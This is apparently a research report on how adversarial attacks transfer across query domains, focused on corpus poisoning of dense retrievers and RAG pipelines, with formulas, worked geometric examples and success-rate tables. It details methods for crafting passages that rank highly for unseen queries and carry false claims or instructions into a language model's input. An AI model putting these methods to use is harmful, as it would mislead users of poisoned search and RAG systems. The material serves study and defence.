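# Attacker knowledge of the victim's queries and the transfer of adversarial attacks across domains

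## Background: attacks prepared before the query is seen

An adversarial attack is a change that someone makes to the input of a machine-learning system, or to the material the system draws on, so that it gives a wrong output or one of the attacker's choosing. The standard example is a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint for people to notice to an image, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to it. In the version that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints, the picture is of a panda and the new label is "gibbon". They computed the pattern η as

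η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J measures the error of a classifier with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises that error, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. The image x stands in the formula, so the attacker must have the photograph before the work can begin.

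Attackers often prepare attacks on search engines before seeing the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, describe an attacker who wants people with questions about Harry Potter to come across the line "Voldemort was right all along!" An optimisation program picks a string of extra words, including "wizard", "Radcliffe" and "trilogy". The attacker appends the string to the line and publishes the result where the search system will index it. When someone later enters a question about Potter, the passage appears among the top results, even though the attacker never saw the question.

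An attacker who adds a fixed pattern to every image sent to a classifier also chooses the pattern before seeing the images. The same is true of an attacker who hides an instruction in the description of a tool that an AI agent (a language model that acts through software) may load, since the instruction is written before the victim's input arrives. In both cases, the attacker can only guess what the inputs will be like and optimise for that guess.

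### Queries, domains and success rates

A query here is any input that the victim system receives in use, such as a search question, an image to classify or a task for an agent. Some of the literature also uses the word for the attacker's own test inputs to the victim, but this report does not. The query distribution describes how likely the victim is to receive each query. A domain is a family of queries that share subject matter or type, such as financial questions or chest X-rays. The attacker optimises the attack on data from a source domain and uses it on queries from a target domain, which may be the same domain.

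One fixed perturbation, text or passage meant to work on many queries is a universal attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the image version its formal definition. Let μ be the distribution of images and k̂(x) the label that the classifier assigns to image x. They look for a single pattern v such that

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P₍ₓ∼μ₎[ k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

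The first condition keeps the pattern small. The second requires the pattern to change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images drawn from μ.

The distribution μ is not directly available, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from a sample of images. Their algorithm goes through the sample one image at a time. If adding v does not change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks v back to the permitted size. With a sample of 10,000 images, the resulting pattern changed 80.8% of GoogLeNet's labels on the sample and 78.9% on 50,000 images not used in the computation. A pattern computed from only 500 images still changed the labels of more than 30% of the unseen images. The attack therefore depends little on which images are in the sample, at least when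 the new images come from the same collection. It is harder to determine whether the attack also works on images from a different collection.

The attack success rate is the share of test queries on which the attacker achieves the aim, but researchers count it in different ways. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, count the attacked images whose label differs from the true one. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, mostly report a "fooling rate", the share of images whose label changes at all. In their tests, weak random noise changed 18% of the classifier ResNet-50's labels, but 29% of its labels on the noisy images were wrong, because it also misclassifies some clean images. The two measures agree only if the test set leaves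 out those images.

For search, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the usual definition: the percentage of queries for which at least one of the attacker's passages appears in the top k results. This percentage depends on the choice of k. When Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages per topic, at least one reached the top 10 for more than half of the queries on average on six of nine search models, and the top 100 for nearly all queries on all nine.

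### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search methods match words. A dense retriever compares numerical representations of meaning instead, in these steps:

1. A neural network, the passage encoder, turns each passage in the collection (the corpus) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The operator stores these vectors in advance.
2. When a query q arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
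3. The system computes the similarity between the query's vector and every stored one. The usual measure, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) sets it out, is the dot product E_q(q)ᵀE_p(p): multiply the matching entries and add up the results.
4. The system returns the k passages with the highest similarity, the top-k.

In an example with two-dimensional vectors, a query at (2, 1) has a dot product of 3 with passage A at (1, 1), 6 with passage B at (3, 0) and 2 with passage C at (0, 2). With k = 2, the system returns B and then A. If an attacker adds a passage whose vector is (4, 2), it scores 10, ranks first and pushes A out of the results. Some retrievers instead use cosine similarity, which divides out the vectors' lengths and compares only their directions. Under that measure, A would have ranked above B. Ben-Tov and Sharif found retrievers that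 use the dot product easier to attack than those that use cosine similarity.

Developers train the two encoders to give a question a vector close to those of the passages that answer it, whatever their wording. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess the wording of the query, because a passage whose vector lies in the right region can rank highly for many phrasings of the same question.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system inserts the text of the top-k passages into a language model's input, next to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. A crafted passage that reaches the top-k can therefore put false claims or instructions into that input. The attacker needs the passage to rank highly and to have the desired effect once it is retrieved. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore build each passage from a fixed opening that contains the message, followed by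 an optimised string, the trigger, that raises its rank. A success rate that counts only appearances in the top-k does not measure whether the passage has the desired effect.

Corpus poisoning means adding crafted passages to the corpus. Unlike training data poisoning, which changes the model, it leaves the retriever unchanged.

### The model, its training data and its queries

An attacker may not know the victim's model, its training data, or the queries it will receive. An attacker who does not know the model can optimise on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and hope for cross-model transfer, where an attack optimised on one model succeeds against another. Wang and colleagues use the term cross-dataset transfer when an attack works even though the surrogate and victim were trained on different data. When the queries are unknown, the relevant kind is cross-domain transfer, which here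 means that an attack optimised on a source domain succeeds in a different target domain, possibly against the same model.

These gaps can occur separately. Many services run a public retriever on private questions, so an attacker can download the model and still know nothing about the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif mention one such retriever with more than 300 million downloads. The reverse occurs when a shop's help assistant runs on a secret model but anyone can guess what its customers ask.

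The literature has not always separated the gaps. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, divides transfer into transfer between models, between learning techniques and between tasks, with no category for a change in the queries alone. Naseer and colleagues do study a change of domain, but in their "cross-domain black-box" setting the attacker also lacks the victim's model, label set and training data. Wang and colleagues likewise describe cross-domain transfer as a shift in both task and meaning. A low success rate in such a setting may come from any of these changes.

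Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a perturbation made to mislead one network could also mislead another on the same image, even when the second network was trained on a different subset of the data. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extended this to perturbations that work across different images. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues trained attacks on paintings, comics or X-rays and used them against classifiers of ordinary photographs. They claimed to be the first to show that this works. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that in 2023 other researchers used open language models to find strings that made ChatGPT and other commercial systems produce harmful content. They add that two groups in 2024 failed to get the same kind of transfer with images between models that take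 both pictures and text.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that an attack on search can transfer across domains and still fail to transfer across models. They optimised 50 short passages against the retriever Contriever, using questions from Natural Questions, a general question-answering collection. When inserted into a corpus of financial texts, these passages reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of the financial questions. Passages built on Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions against Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever trained further on real search queries, and they never succeeded against other families of retriever.

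Image perturbations transfer better between models, though they also become less effective. The universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-F changed 93.7% of that network's labels and 42.1% of the labels from VGG-16, a larger related network.

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. Suppose one network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The Qs cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input harms both equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the output of the first network changes by w · δ and that of the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation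 in H dimensions, the harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, has mean zero and variance 1/H, so hardly any of it transfers in large networks.

By this account, the crafted search passages could have transferred, because they are text and so change the input. But the proof assumes that the two networks give the same output for every input. Contriever and Contriever-ms may rank normal prose similarly and still differ on strings of words that no person would write.

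### What a fair test of query knowledge needs

To measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the queries, an experimenter has to vary that knowledge and keep everything else fixed. The victim must stay the same because differences between victims are often larger than any effect of knowing the queries. With a single crafted passage, Zhong and colleagues reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of test questions on Contriever but for none on DPR, a retriever trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages. The attack budget must also stay the same, whether it is the largest permitted change to a pixel in image attacks or the number and length of inserted passages in search attacks. On Contriever-ms, the same method's success rate rose from 0.5% with one passage to 80.9% with fifty.

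The test also needs two reference points. A matched-domain result, from an attack optimised on the victim's own kind of query, shows the most that better knowledge could be expected to add. A random or unoptimised baseline shows what the attacker would achieve without optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues included such a baseline and found that their universal pattern changed 85% of one classifier's labels, while a random pattern of the same size changed 10%.

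Naseer and colleagues report both reference points, but in separate experiments. The results can be compared because both experiments use the same victim (the classifier VGG-19) and the same 50,000 test photographs, and both let the attack change each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack is a generator, a network that turns any image into a perturbed copy. The attacker trains it in advance and then applies it to each query.

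| Model used to build the attack | Training images | Labels changed on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | None | 23.6% |
| VGG-19 itself | ImageNet photographs (matched) | 99.8% |
| VGG-19 itself | Comics | 99.8% |
| VGG-19 itself | Paintings | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs (matched) | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.8% |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 85.9% |
| ChexNet (detects pneumonia) | Comics | 48.5% |
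| ChexNet (detects pneumonia) | Paintings | 47.1% |
| ChexNet (detects pneumonia) | Chest X-rays | 40.8% |

An attacker who has the victim's model does almost as well training on images from another domain as on images from the victim's. With a surrogate such as ResNet-152, the attack does four to seven points worse when trained on images from another domain. The ChexNet results are 17 to 25 points above noise, but there is no matched result for that surrogate, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the images and how much from the model.

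Differences are also harder to see when results are near 100%. When Naseer and colleagues lowered the limit to 7 brightness steps, the gap between paintings and photographs on VGG-19 grew from 0.2 points to about 2. A high limit also makes an attack look more effective than it is. The paper's conclusion reports a success rate of about 88% for the X-ray generator, but that was at a limit of 32 steps, where noise alone changed 61% of the labels.

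For text, the natural baseline is the attacker's message with no optimised words. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on queries that the attacker knew in advance, and it never reached the top 10. They also tested a cruder method, repeating the query after the message, and gave every method the same length of added text. On one retriever, E5, repetition reached the top 10 for 58.8% of the queries, while the optimisation method of Zhong and colleagues did so for only 35.3%. Without the repetition baseline, 35.3% might have looked like a success. Wang and colleagues found similar cases among image attacks, where newer methods did not beat established ones when all were tested under identical conditions.

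Finally, the experimenter should test the attack in the form in which the victim will receive it. Wang and colleagues recommend saving attacked images as ordinary image files before testing, because this rounds off the fine decimal values on which some attacks depend. Text attacks can fail for a similar reason. Language models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the tokens an attacker has optimised may change when they are written out as plain text and split into tokens again. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the older method's poor performance mainly to such changes in its passages.

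## How knowledge of the queries enters the attack

Let s(a, q) be 1 if the attack a achieves its aim on the query q and 0 if it does not, and let T be the victim's query distribution. The attacker's true objective is the expected success rate over T:

maximise E₍q∼T₎[ s(a, q) ].

The attacker cannot compute this, because T is unknown. Even with T in hand, s would be a poor guide, since most small changes to a crafted text leave it at 0 and give no hint whether the text is getting closer. The attacker therefore collects some queries q₁, …, qₙ, picks a score ℓ that rises gradually as the attack nears success, and solves

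maximise (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(a, qᵢ).

In attacks on dense retrievers, ℓ is usually the similarity between the query and the crafted passage, while in attacks on image classifiers it is usually the classifier's error. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* gives both the expected similarity over the query distribution and the training-set average used in its place in practice.

The attacker's knowledge of the victim's queries determines how well the sample represents T. If the attacker draws the n queries from T, the average approaches the expectation over T as n grows. If the attacker draws them from a different source distribution S, the average instead approaches the expectation over S, which may be far from the one over T.

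### Levels of knowledge

Attackers can know more or less about the queries. From most to least, an attacker may have:

- the exact queries, word for word;
- a sample on a known concept, such as some questions about vaccines, though not the ones that will arrive;
- a sample from a broad mixture, with questions on every subject that the victim's users ask about;
- a sample from another domain, such as general web questions when the victim answers financial ones;
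- no queries, only the message to spread.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's threat model has three kinds of attacker. The "Knows All" attacker has a finite list of queries and is tested on the same list. Most earlier attacks on retrieval assumed this, usually with a single query. The "Knows What" attacker knows the concept the queries are about. To test this attacker, they chose eight concepts, including "Potter", "mortgage" and "golf", from MSMARCO, a large collection of real search queries. They gave the attacker half of the queries on each concept and tested on the other half. They also checked for near copies across the two halves, and found that a test query was rarely as similar to its closest match in the attacker's half as two paraphrases of one sentence are to each other.

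The "Knows (Almost) Nothing" attacker targets queries on all subjects at once. The name is misleading, because the attacker has a sample of queries from the same distribution as the test queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker 25,000 queries, a random 5% of MSMARCO's training queries, and tested the attack on about 7,000 evaluation queries from the same collection. The attacker has not seen the test queries but can learn from the sample how often people ask about medicine or travel and how they phrase their questions. Zhong and colleagues also assumed such a sample in their main experiments. An attacker without one would have to use queries from another domain or none at all. Both papers test transfer to other collections separately.

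Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that the queries worth targeting usually depend on the content being promoted, so even an attacker who has seen no queries knows something about which ones to target. Someone who spreads a false claim about a vaccine wants to reach people who ask about that vaccine, and the words of the claim may already place its vector near the vectors of their queries.

An attacker may also know only part of a query. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, gave their attacker none, two, four or all of a query's terms, excluding very short and very common words. How much two terms reveal depends on the query's length. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, queries have 2.48 such terms on average, so two terms cover 57.6% of the queries completely. Among 162 long queries from SciFact, a collection of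 scientific claims, two random terms reveal only 19.9% of the terms on average, but still put a crafted document in the top 10 for 39.5% of the queries. Sung and colleagues also tested an attacker who receives the rarest terms instead of random ones, which they treat as a separate, better-informed case because identifying the rarest terms requires corpus statistics as well as the query.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks more coarsely, into those on a fixed set of known queries and those with an aggregate target, such as unknown future queries. It places 31 of 64 attack papers in the aggregate group, but only 2 of 56 defence papers. Some of the 31 attack papers cover extracting private records through repeated questions, so fewer than 31 study content crafted for unseen queries.

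### The centroid objective

Against a dense retriever, success has a simple form. A crafted passage with vector v enters the top k for a query q when its similarity to q exceeds a threshold τ(q), which is the similarity between q and the passage that ranks k-th in the clean corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif derive an objective for a single passage from this in four steps:

1. Start with the probability, over queries from T, that E_q(q) · v > τ(q), where E_q(q) is the query's vector.
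2. Replace the probability with the share of the n sample queries for which the inequality holds.
3. Drop the threshold, since the attacker cannot read the corpus and does not know τ(q). Maximise the average similarity instead.
4. Take v outside the sum: (1/n) · Σᵢ E_q(qᵢ) · v = [ (1/n) · Σᵢ E_q(qᵢ) ] · v = c · v.

The vector c is the centroid of the sample queries, so the attacker needs a passage whose vector has the highest possible similarity to c. Zhong and colleagues had already optimised the average similarity given in step 3. Step 4 shows that the attacker's knowledge of the queries enters the optimisation only through c. Two samples with the same centroid therefore give the same target, even if they have no subject in common.

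GASLITE, the algorithm of Ben-Tov and Sharif, uses the queries only to compute c at the start, so the rest of the procedure is the same whether c comes from one query or from 25,000. It begins with a trigger of 100 arbitrary tokens. In each of 100 rounds, it picks 20 positions in the trigger and uses the gradient of the similarity to shortlist 128 replacement tokens for each. It then goes through the positions one at a time, trying the replacements and keeping the token that brings the passage closest to c.

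If the query vectors and v all have length 1, the best v points in the direction of c, and its average similarity to the sample queries equals the length of c. The square of that length is the average dot product over all pairs of sample queries, including each query paired with itself. Queries on one subject usually lie close together, so their centroid is long and a single passage can be very similar to all of them. If the queries are scattered, their centroid is short, and the best passage may be only moderately similar to most of them.

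A modest sample of queries is often enough to estimate the centroid closely. For independently drawn queries with vectors of length 1, the expected squared distance between the sample's centroid and the true centroid μ is (1 − ‖μ‖²)/n, where n is the number of queries. If μ has length 0.8 and the attacker has 100 queries, this is 0.0036, or a typical error of 0.06. More queries from the same distribution reduce the error further. If the queries come from another domain, collecting more of them does not reduce the distance between the two domains' centroids.

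Without the threshold in step 3, the passage that maximises the objective may succeed on fewer queries than another passage would. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that a passage which fully maximises the objective is guaranteed to appear in the top k. With cosine similarity, this holds for a single query, because the passage's vector can point in exactly the query's direction, but it can fail for several. Suppose two queries lie at right angles and success requires a cosine above 0.8. The centroid points halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, which gives a cosine of 0.71. A passage there fails on both queries, whereas a passage aimed at one of them would succeed on that one. In their concept experiments, however, average similarity and success rose together during the optimisation.

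If the retriever uses the dot product, the attacker can also gain by making v longer. This raises c · v without limit, and once v is long enough, the crafted passage will outrank ordinary passages for every query whose dot product with v is positive. The attacker then needs to know only roughly where the queries lie. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the passages they crafted against such retrievers had much longer vectors than ordinary passages, and that the attack succeeded more often on the models where these vectors were longest.

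### A worked example

In this invented example, queries and passages are arrows of length 1 in a plane. An attack succeeds on a query when the cosine of the angle between passage and query exceeds 0.8, meaning they are less than about 37 degrees apart. The queries of domain A are at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and those of domain B are at 70, 90 and 110 degrees.

| What the attacker inserts | Angle | Success in A | Success in B |
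|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised text | 60° | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One passage optimised for A | 20° | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| One passage optimised for A and B together | 55° | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Two passages, from two clusters | 20° and 90° | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Suppose the victim receives queries from domain B, but the attacker has only queries from domain A. The centroid of the A queries points to 20 degrees. A passage at that angle is within 20 degrees of every query in A but 50 degrees from the nearest query in B, so it succeeds on all of A and none of B.

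The attacker would have had more success in B without optimising the text. At 60 degrees, the unoptimised text already succeeded on the B queries at 70 and 90 degrees. Optimising it for A moved it to 20 degrees, which raised success in A from 1/3 to 3/3 and lowered success in B from 2/3 to 0/3. If the attacker then tested it on more queries from A, they would see the improvement in A but not the loss in B.

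An attacker who knows all six queries but has only one passage would aim it at the pooled centroid, at 55 degrees. The passage succeeds on four queries and misses the two at the ends, at 0 and 110 degrees. No other direction does better, because one passage can only reach queries within an arc of about 74 degrees, and no such arc contains five of them. The average cosine is 0.79, compared with 0.96 for the passage that targets A alone.

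Pooling helps here because the domains are close together. If the B queries lay 30 degrees further away, at 100, 120 and 140 degrees, the pooled centroid would be at 70 degrees. A passage there would succeed on only two of the six queries, while a passage at 20 degrees would still succeed on three.

### Using more passages in place of knowledge

A search attack succeeds if at least one crafted passage appears in the top k results. Adding more crafted passages therefore cannot lower its success rate, because a new passage can push out an older crafted one only by entering the top k itself. An attacker who adds one fixed pattern to every image cannot add more patterns in the same way, because the same pattern has to work on all of the images.

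Zhong and colleagues used this to extend their attack to several passages, and Ben-Tov and Sharif adopted the same approach. The attacker uses k-means clustering to divide the sample queries into as many groups as there are passages. K-means assigns each query vector to the nearest centroid, recomputes the centroids, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attacker then optimises one passage for each centroid.

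In the worked example, k-means with two clusters separates the queries of A from those of B and gives centroids at 20 and 90 degrees. The two passages succeed on all six queries. The attacker doesn't need to know which domain the victim serves, or even that there are two domains, because the algorithm finds the groups from the vectors. A larger budget therefore makes up for not knowing which part of the mixture the victim's queries will come from.

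When the attacker's sample leaves out the victim's domain, k-means cannot reliably produce passages that succeed there. Suppose the attacker has only the A queries. K-means can group the queries at 0 and 20 degrees and leave the one at 40 alone, which gives passages at 10 and 40 degrees. The passage at 40 also succeeds on the B query at 70. K-means could also group the queries at 20 and 40 degrees, which gives passages at 0 and 30 degrees, and neither succeeds in B. Both groupings fit the A queries equally well, so the attacker cannot tell which is better.

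Each extra passage also requires a separate run of the optimisation, and a mixture of many subjects needs many passages because its queries point in many directions. For the broad mixture, Ben-Tov and Sharif crafted up to 100 passages. To estimate the effect of larger budgets, up to about 1,000 passages (only about 0.01% of the corpus), they simulated a "perfect" attack that places vectors exactly at the cluster centroids without finding text to match them.

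K-means does not necessarily give the best grouping. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They compare it to the set cover problem, in which one has to cover a collection of items with as few of the available subsets as possible. In simulations with the perfect attack, k-means generally did better than the other grouping methods they tried. On some retrievers, though, a greedy method that picks the direction reaching the most queries at each step did slightly better with fewer than 100 passages, by about half a percentage point in one case. Unlike k-means, the greedy method requires access to the corpus, because it uses the similarity of each query to its tenth-ranked passage.

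### A bound on the difference between domains

How much can success fall when the attacker optimises on one distribution and attacks another? Let W be the set of queries on which a given attack succeeds. Its success rate is P_S(W) on the source distribution and P_T(W) on the target distribution. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of queries:

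TV(S, T) = sup_B | P_S(B) − P_T(B) |.

W is one such set, so

| P_S(W) − P_T(W) | ≤ TV(S, T).

Suppose, as another invented example, that 50% of one bank's questions are about accounts, 30% about loans and 20% about tax. At a second bank the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the questions within each subject follow the same distribution as at the first. The total variation distance between the two banks' questions is 0.1, so an attack that succeeds on 85% of the first bank's questions must succeed on between 75% and 95% of the second's.

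A related bound applies to an attacker who optimises on a broad mixture that contains the target domain. If the target domain makes up a share w of the mixture, the failure rate on the target is at most the failure rate on the mixture divided by w. An attack that fails on 2% of the mixture fails on at most 20% of a domain that makes up a tenth of it. If the domain makes up a hundredth, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

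Both bounds assume that the victim's corpus stays the same. If the target system has a different corpus, its other passages may be stronger or weaker competitors, and the attack will succeed on a different set of queries. The first bound then needs an extra term for the share of target queries whose outcome changes with the corpus.

The total variation bound is closely related to the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns how well a classifier trained on one domain performs on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) bounds a classifier's error on the target domain by the sum of its error on the source domain, a distance between the two input distributions, and a measure of how much the correct labels differ between the domains. The distance, d₁, is twice the total variation distance. An attack fits this framework if we treat it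 as a classifier that outputs 1 for the queries on which it succeeds, and take 1 as the correct label for every query. The classifier's error is then the attack's failure rate.

Ben-David and colleagues argue against relying on d₁ because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They also find it too strict because it considers every measurable set of inputs, including sets that no classifier under study could produce. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) adds that total variation tends to be very large.

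When two domains share no queries, their total variation distance is 1, so the bound limits the difference in success rates to 100 percentage points, which holds for any two rates. Total variation does not measure how similar queries are. It treats "how do I block my card?" and "how can I block my card?" as entirely different, although a dense retriever gives them nearly the same vector.

Domains A and B in the worked example do not overlap, so their total variation distance is also 1. The passage at 20 degrees succeeds on all of A and none of B, the largest possible difference, but the passage at 55 degrees succeeds on two thirds of each. High transfer, such as Zhong and colleagues found on financial questions, is therefore possible even when domains do not overlap. Zhong and colleagues also report that overlap between the training and test queries does not by itself explain their transfer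 results.

Ben-David and colleagues replace d₁ with a measure that considers only the sets of inputs on which two available classifiers disagree. Leaving out the error from finite samples, their second bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of a classifier h on the source and the target. The term d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often two available classifiers disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of the two errors that any one available classifier achieves. For attacks, λ is large if no available attack works well on both domains. In the worked example, the best single passage fails on a third of the queries in each domain, so λ is 2/3, but with two passages it is zero.

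This bound can be informative even when total variation is not. If a retriever places the queries of two domains so close together that any passage succeeds about equally often on both, d_HΔH will be small even though the domains share no queries. The bound does not help in the worked example, because a passage can succeed on all of A and none of B, which makes the middle term as large as possible.

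Even so, source data alone cannot guarantee success on an unknown target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about learners that see only source data and may face either of two target problems, and it also applies to an attacker who has only the A queries. Any passage between about 4 and 36 degrees succeeds on all three of them. If the victim receives the B queries, 35 degrees is better than 20, because the passage then also succeeds on the query at 70 degrees. But if the victim's queries lie on the other side of A, at −30, −50 and −70 degrees, the attacker should choose 5 degrees, to reach the query at −30. The A queries give the attacker no reason to prefer either 5 or 35 degrees over the other.

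## Search attacks with known, partly known and unknown queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine retrievers at three levels of attacker knowledge: one known query, a sample of queries on a known concept, and a sample from a broad mixture of subjects. They inserted the crafted passages into MSMARCO's corpus of 8.8 million passages and counted a success when at least one crafted passage reached the top 10. Each crafted passage began with malicious text. In the concept attacks, this was a short negative opinion about the concept, such as the claim that mortgages keep people in debt. In the other attacks, it was a toxic statement from a public dataset.

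GASLITE uses a gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, but the gradient only estimates which ones will help, and the estimate can be poor because swapping a whole token is a large change. GASLITE therefore averages the gradient over 50 variants of the trigger, each with one token changed at random. It also discards any candidate whose tokens would change on conversion to text. In a test with one passage against the retriever E5, the full method succeeded on 84.6% of queries about Harry Potter. It succeeded on 71.2% without the averaging and 74.4% without the token check. Crafting one passage takes nearly an hour on a single graphics card, so an attack with 100 passages takes about 90 hours.

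### Success at each level

The table gives GASLITE's success rates. In the concept and broad attacks, the test queries were ones the attacker had not seen.

| Retriever (similarity measure) | Known query, 1 passage | Known concept, 1 passage | Known concept, 10 passages | Broad mixture, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (dot product) | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS (dot product) | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
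| Arctic (cosine) | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 (cosine) | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE (dot product) | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet (dot product) | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 (cosine) | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM (cosine) | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet (cosine) | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

When GASLITE targeted one known query at a time, its crafted passage ranked first for all 50 test queries on every retriever. Each crafted passage's vector was closer to the query's vector than any genuine answer's was. For the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", the crafted passage had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the query on E5, while the best genuine passage, which names the horse, had 0.91.

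In the concept attacks with ten passages, results varied between concepts as well as between retrievers. The standard deviation across concepts was 8 to 15 points on every retriever except the two Contrievers. Some of the success came from popular queries that resembled ones in the attacker's sample, so Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on the 30% of unseen queries least similar to the sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage", which shows that most of the success did not depend on near matches.

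Against the broad mixture, a single passage reached the top 10 for almost no queries on most retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the results with 100 passages as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine models fall in that range, while two are well above it and three are below. The crafted passages often came close to the top 10. On E5, they reached the top 10 for 9.5% of the queries and the top 100 for 56%.

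These figures understate the value of knowing the queries, because attackers with less knowledge used more passages (1, 10 and then 100). On E5, success falls from 100% to 70% to 10% with those numbers of passages, but from 100% to 43% to about zero with one passage at every level of knowledge. On MiniLM, one passage aimed at a known concept succeeded on 12.4% of that concept's queries, while 100 passages aimed at the broad mixture succeeded on 0.9% of its queries.

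Some of this fall would occur even if the attacker knew every query, because the levels also differ in how many queries the attack has to cover. In the Harry Potter test on E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif scored the passage on the same queries they had used to build it, and it still missed 15% of them. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a similar loss for a different attack. A document optimised for two related queries reached the top 10 in 76.3% of cases, and one optimised for five did so in 58.4%. In *UniC-RAG* (2025), texts optimised for large clusters of queries had a retrieval success rate of 53.7%, and the attack did better when the clusters were balanced in size. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test an attacker who knows the exact wording of a long list of queries on many subjects, so their results cannot show exactly how much of the fall comes from not knowing the queries and how much from the variety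 of the queries.

### Copying queries into the passage

An attacker who knows the queries can also skip optimisation and simply copy them into the passage after the malicious text. With one known query, this put the passage in the top 10 for 31% to 96% of the queries, depending on the retriever.

Copying the query works even better in small collections, where the crafted document has fewer competitors. Sung and colleagues used two corpora of about 5,200 and 3,600 documents and inserted five documents per query. When each inserted document contained the full query, at least one reached the top 10 for every query on BGE-small, a dense retriever. They tested partial knowledge on a different retriever that combines word matching with a simpler vector method. On long queries, using four random query terms (about 40% of the total) instead of two raised the success rate from 39.5% to 89.5%.

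For a known concept, copying mostly fails. With ten passages, it succeeded on about 1% of unseen queries, averaged across the nine retrievers, compared with 16% for the older optimisation method of Zhong and colleagues and more than 60% for GASLITE. This is probably because a passage listing many questions has a vector that is not close enough to any one of them. Lack of space does not seem to be the reason, since ten triggers have room for roughly a hundred queries and the attacker had about 60 for Harry Potter, yet copying succeeded on only 5% of the unseen Potter queries on E5.

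Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested an attacker who can see the search results. A language model summarised the top-ranked passage for each sample query, and the attacker used the summary in place of the trigger. On E5 this succeeded on 18% of the Potter queries and 2% of the mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE. Even an attacker who knows the likely queries and their best answers therefore gains little without optimisation.

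The next table compares the three methods on three retrievers.

| Retriever | Method | Known query, 1 passage | Known concept, 1 passage | Broad mixture, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | Copying | 90.2% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Arctic | Older optimiser | 100% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Arctic | GASLITE | 100% | 51.4% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Copying | 58.8% | 0% | 0% |
| E5 | Older optimiser | 35.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
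| E5 | GASLITE | 100% | 42.6% | 9.5% |
| MiniLM | Copying | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniLM | Older optimiser | 100% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| MiniLM | GASLITE | 100% | 12.4% | 0.9% |

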